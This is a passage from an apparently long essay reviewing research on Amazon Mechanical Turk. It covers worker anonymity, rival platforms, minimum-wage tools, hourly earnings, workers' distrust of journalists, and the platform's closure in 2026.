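Two years before Lease warned that Mechanical Turk workers were too easy to identify, he had proposed a way for them to share their identities. In *Enabling Trust in Crowd Labor Relations through Identity Sharing*, Klinger and Lease (2011) suspected that anonymity was a major cause of both careless work and fraud by requesters, because a cheat could open a new account. They built a prototype that let workers and requesters link their Mechanical Turk accounts to Facebook, reasoning that few people would risk a reputation built up over years for tasks that paid less than five cents. Requesters could search for workers by language or location, and workers could look up a requester before taking a job.

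Workers would have chosen to use this system, whereas Amazon had linked their accounts without making the consequences clear. But if the system succeeded, that choice would become less free. Requesters who searched it would never see the workers who had stayed out, and once enough good jobs went to people with profiles, workers who stayed anonymous would lose their chance at them.

A real name also makes a wrong rejection more harmful. The bird expert's two hundred rejections damaged her approval rate on Mechanical Turk, but with her Facebook profile attached, they could also damage her reputation elsewhere. Klinger and Lease recognised the danger of online slander. They suggested studying a compromise in which workers would have an identity that they could not discard but that did not reveal who they were.

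Amazon was in a good position to offer this. According to its *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity*, Amazon checked official identity documents for each worker in the United States, so it could have confirmed that an account belonged to one real person without naming her. But a reputation that only Amazon can vouch for is of little use on another platform. The career ladder in "The Future of Crowd Work" depends on credentials that workers can take with them, and a worker who shows the same record in two places links her accounts, much as Amazon linked Jane's. A detailed record might identify her even without a shared ID, because few people, for example, both label gulls and translate Estonian.

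A platform could limit the risk by certifying only the skills a job requires, such as telling one gull from another, without listing every task a worker has done. That might be enough for a trusted labeller, but an employer filling the most senior roles needs to know whom it is employing. Workers would have to give up some anonymity as they advanced, and a platform could at most let them decide when to reveal their identity and to whom.

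Requesters have a weaker claim to anonymity than workers, because they control the pay and judge the work. Xia and colleagues recommended that every task state who posted it, what data it collects and how the requester will use that data, and that platforms suspend requesters who break those terms. Workers could then judge a requester's reputation without revealing anything about themselves.

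## Platforms, pay and workers' own accounts, 2013 to 2026

Many of the problems that concerned Lease, from one-sided rejections to exposed WorkerIDs, came from Amazon's choices. Other companies had made different choices, but researchers rarely studied their platforms. In *Beyond AMT*, Vakharia and Lease (2013) argued that researchers who know only one platform will mistake its limits for those of crowd work itself. They compared this to learning about programming only through Basic.

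Vakharia and Lease showed how the design of Mechanical Turk had shaped research. The site had no worker profiles, so researchers treated workers as interchangeable. Researchers did not trust workers, so they kept inventing ways to check answers. They also expected workers to come and go, which ruled out any job that needed continuity. Vakharia and Lease asked how the same studies might have turned out on a platform where workers had known skills, hourly pay and a chance of promotion. The question matters to workers too, because if other companies can manage without low trust and tiny tasks, those conditions look less inevitable.

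### Seven other platforms

Vakharia and Lease compared ClickWorker, CloudFactory, CrowdComputing Systems, CrowdFlower, CrowdSource, MobileWorks and oDesk. They read company websites, blogs, news articles and research papers, and sorted what they found into categories inspired by "The Future of Crowd Work". They then asked each company to comment on its entry, and four did.

One category, "Ethics & Sustainability", covered what a platform did to treat workers well and how it weighed this against cost. Its evidence is some of the thinnest in the comparison, and Vakharia and Lease had nothing to enter for ClickWorker or CrowdComputing Systems. CrowdSource said it sought to provide fair pay. CrowdFlower, which Christopher Otey sued, reported high satisfaction among its workers. Vakharia and Lease did not survey workers, so these entries mostly record what companies said about their own conduct.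 The comparison is more useful on how the platforms worked, where three of them differed sharply.

MobileWorks, which focused on India, Jamaica and Pakistan, set prices itself. Its software estimated the time and effort a task would need and took account of hourly wages where the worker lived. If a label takes 36 seconds, a worker can do 100 in an hour, so a target of $2 an hour means paying 2 cents a label, and a target of $7.25 means paying 7.25 cents. This is one answer to Lease's early question about what fair pay means in a global economy. But local wages may be too low to live on, and tying pay to them gives requesters a reason to prefer workers in poorer countries.

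MobileWorks also penalised inaccurate work less harshly. Workers whose accuracy fell below 80 per cent earned 75 per cent of full pay, and a worker who disagreed with the majority's answer could ask a manager to review it. Under those rules the bird expert would have kept $7.50 of her $10 and could have appealed for the rest.

CloudFactory, based in Nepal, had everyone work in small teams. Applicants took a test lasting half an hour, had a Skype interview and then took a second test. Those who passed had to form or join a team before they got any work. Each team's leader ran weekly meetings where members shared knowledge and trained for tasks. This gave workers colleagues, which Mechanical Turk did not. But the company judged members partly on their team's performance, so a slow worker might face pressure from colleagues as well as from the company. CloudFactory also trained workers in "character"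 and set teams challenges to help others in their community. Some workers may have valued this, but it is a lot to ask of people who came to transcribe audio.

On oDesk, workers set their own hourly rates and had public profiles with their names, pictures, work histories and ratings. Requesters paid only for hours recorded in a "Work Diary", which included the screenshots and webcam pictures that Wolfson and Lease had described. The surveillance was intrusive, but workers could also use the diary as evidence that they had done the work. People in the United States and Canada who worked at least 30 hours a week could get group health insurance and a retirement savings plan, which most crowd workers elsewhere were not offered.

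Vakharia and Lease thought that platforms like these helped people imagine ethical paid crowd work. They also doubted that unpaid work was clearly more ethical than paid work, which partly answers another of Lease's early questions. They noted that no platform yet let requesters see workers' identities when a task called for it and hide them when it did not.

### A minimum wage for microtasks

In *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work* (2017), Mankar, Shah and Lease asked requesters and workers on Mechanical Turk whether they would support a rule that every task must pay at least the minimum wage. They also posted a dummy task with a notice that workers could not do it because it paid less than their local minimum wage, and invited comments. This was the "design activism" of the title, since it confronted workers with the rule in practice.

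Among the workers who gave an opinion, two-thirds of Indians favoured the rule and two-thirds of Americans opposed it. One likely reason is that a task that works out at $2 an hour could stay open to someone whose legal minimum is lower, but would close to an American, whose minimum is $7.25. Unless requesters paid more, American workers would have had fewer tasks.

Of the 51 requesters who favoured a minimum wage, only 10 said they would enforce it. Mankar and colleagues built a public tool that looks up the minimum wage for a worker's location, so that requesters could not blame ignorance or inconvenience for not paying it.

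Two years later, *Fair Work*, by Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, automated the payment itself. A requester adds one line of code to a task, and the system asks workers how long the task took, combines their answers and pays a bonus if the rate falls short of the target wage. If a 5-cent label takes a minute, a wage of $7.25 an hour requires about 12 cents, so each worker gets 7 cents more. In tests, the system estimated the right payment more accurately than requesters did.

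Fair Work is the better remedy for a worker who needs the job, because she keeps the task and the requester pays the difference. Workers have an incentive to overstate how long a task took, although combining many workers' reports limits what one person can gain. The larger weakness is that both tools depend on requesters who want to pay more, and a requester who pays 5 cents because nobody prevents it has no reason to add the line of code.

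### What workers earned

Neither tool pays workers for the time they spend looking for tasks. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2018) tried to include that time in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. Their data came from a browser add-on that showed workers the hourly rates of tasks. It logged 3.8 million tasks from 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017.

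The simplest way to calculate an hourly wage from these records is to divide the reward for each task by the time between accepting and submitting it. This can understate wages because workers often accept several tasks at once so that nobody else can take them. Suppose a worker accepts three 5-cent tasks at noon and submits one at 12:01, one at 12:02 and one at 12:03. The simple method counts one, two and three minutes, a total of six, and gives a wage of $1.50 an hour. She worked for three minutes and earned $3 an hour.

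Hara and colleagues therefore also grouped overlapping tasks into a single stretch of work, measured from the first acceptance to the last submission. In another version, they joined tasks less than a minute apart, assuming the worker spent the gap looking for the next one, but this still leaves out longer searches.

Estimates of workers' hourly earnings varied little by method, with a median of $1.77 to $2.11 and a mean of $3.13 to $3.48. Only 111 workers, about 4 per cent, averaged more than the federal minimum wage by the simple method. Half of them had done no more than 12 tasks, so a high hourly rate often came from a few well-paid tasks rather than a steady income.

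The average requester, however, paid $11.58 an hour. Both figures can be true because requesters who paid badly posted far more work. If nine requesters each post ten tasks at $12 an hour and a tenth posts ten thousand at $2, the average requester pays $11, but almost every task pays $2. A minimum wage that only conscientious requesters adopt would therefore do little for the typical worker.

Hara and colleagues identified three kinds of unpaid work: searching for tasks, doing work that requesters reject, and starting tasks without submitting them. They had approval records for fewer than a third of the tasks, so the cost of rejection is hard to measure.

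Their data are also relevant to Silberman's argument that averages per worker understate pay, because professionals do most of the work at better rates. Workers in the study earned an average of $95.96 and spent an average of 54 hours on tasks, or about $1.78 an hour. Overlapping tasks and tasks left open may have inflated the hours. But the average hour would pay $6, the bottom of the range that many professionals reported to Silberman's team, only if the true time were less than a third of the recorded time.

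Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, reached a more favourable view. The American workers they surveyed reported earning about $9 an hour, and most did not consider requesters abusive. One co-author, Jonathan Robinson, had announced TurkPrime's tool for masking WorkerIDs, and TurkPrime had a commercial interest in researchers continuing to use Mechanical Turk.

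The samples may explain part of the gap between $2 and $9 an hour. Moss and colleagues surveyed only Americans, while Hara and colleagues studied people who had chosen to install a tool for checking pay. Memory probably matters too, since workers estimating their hourly rate may forget time they spent finding tasks. The logs are better evidence than the survey of what the work paid, but worse evidence of how workers felt about it. Many of those surveyed were more content than a wage of $2 an hour would suggest.

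### Workers who did not want to be interviewed

Du and Lease studied workers' own views in *Voices of Workers* (2023). While reading workers' online forums, they had noticed that workers repeatedly responded coldly to interview requests. They collected 26 threads from r/mturk, a Reddit forum that had more than 80,000 members in September 2021. In some threads a journalist or researcher was looking for workers to interview, and in 12 others workers discussed news coverage of themselves. The threads covered six years and had between 3 and 89 comments each. Du and Lease labelled the meaning of each comment and then looked for themes across the threads.

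When workers were asked for interviews, their first reply was often about money. "Want work from a turker? Post a HIT on the platform", one wrote, using "HIT", Amazon's term for a task. Another had given The New York Times a 70-minute interview without pay. Journalists don't usually pay their sources, but these workers saw an interview as time they could have spent earning.

Many workers also distrusted the press. One had given two interviews and felt misrepresented both times. Others complained that reporters interviewed beginners or had decided on the story in advance. They were tired of reading that they were underpaid and exploited, and one called comparisons with slavery offensive. They also objected to being called "MTurks" because, as one explained, MTurk is the platform and they are workers.

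Some workers thought that any publicity would cost them money. An article that presented Mechanical Turk as exploitative might drive requesters away, while one that presented it as a good way to earn would bring in more workers to compete for the same tasks. Du and Lease pointed out that bad publicity might also put off competing workers, and good publicity might attract requesters. But workers concentrated on what they could lose, which is understandable given that they had no control over the supply of work.

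As the discussions grew longer, some workers described their widely different circumstances. One made about $10 an hour and spent it on bubble tea and Christmas presents. Another did crowd work in a coffee shop during her daughter's volleyball practice. A mother of three could not work outside the home because two of her children had significant special needs. A worker who wrote "I turk to survive" was too unwell to go out to work and had no health insurance.

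Skill also affected earnings. One worker claimed that people who used scripts (small programs that speed up the work) could make $40 in the time others took to make $4. Some workers treated the work as a proper job with a steep learning curve, while others did not consider it a job.

Du and Lease concluded that it was hard to support such a varied workforce through any single intervention, policy or regulation. They warned that well-meant efforts could harm and anger the workers. For example, many Indian workers wanted the proposed minimum wage, but many American workers saw it as a threat.

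But variety among workers is by itself a weak argument against general rules. An ordinary minimum wage covers both a teenager saving for a camera and a parent paying rent. Both would also benefit from a rule requiring requesters to explain rejections. The stronger objection is that requesters may respond to a rule by offering less work, and that does not depend on how much workers differ.

The evidence also comes from a narrow source. Du and Lease acknowledged that they had missed workers who did not post or who used other forums. One commenter said that the highest earners were too busy to visit r/mturk. Du and Lease found some threads by searching for "journalist" and "interview", so they were likely to find arguments about the press. Workers who were happy to be interviewed could also have replied to the reporter privately, leaving only the refusals in public view. The threads show that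 hostility to journalists was common among the workers who replied, but not how common it was among workers generally.

Some workers did seek attention. Du and Lease cite an earlier campaign, Dynamo, in which workers and researchers wrote guidelines for academic requesters and a letter asking Amazon for fairer treatment. Kauffman later worked on the Data Workers' Inquiry, which brings workers' experiences to the public. These workers had a say in how their stories were told, a say that the people on r/mturk felt journalists had denied them.

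Du and Lease disclosed that Lease was supported as an Amazon Scholar, under a programme in which academics work with Amazon while keeping their university posts. They stated that their opinions were their own. The connection matters because Amazon owns Mechanical Turk, and a paper that questions stories of exploitation there suits the company. However, the comments came from a public forum, the paper quotes many of them directly, and Du and Lease called the platform opaque and accepted that working conditions might not be ideal.

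### The end of Mechanical Turk

The fear of losing work came true in 2026. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, the site stopped taking new customers on 30 July, but existing users would not be affected. Less than four weeks later, Amazon announced that the site would close on 30 September. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner with the news, and that most workers she met heard it from one another. Amazon sent an email two days after the news broke.

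Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). AI may have reduced the site's value by doing some of the tasks directly and by making it harder to know whether a person had done the rest. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study that found up to 46 per cent of workers used AI to complete tasks. That estimate came from a single text-summarising task, so it is a poor guide to AI use in surveys or image labelling.

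Some people still depended on the site. Krista Pawloski, a worker and Turkopticon organiser, said in *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (TechRadar) that some were doing the work more or less full time and were worried. In the In These Times article *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, she recalled starting in 2008 while on maternity leave. *‘Losing a piece of my life’* (Schlosser, 2026) describes both nostalgia and anxiety on workers' forums.

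Requesters had until 30 October to approve finished work and pay bonuses, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026). Transaction records will remain available until 28 January 2027.
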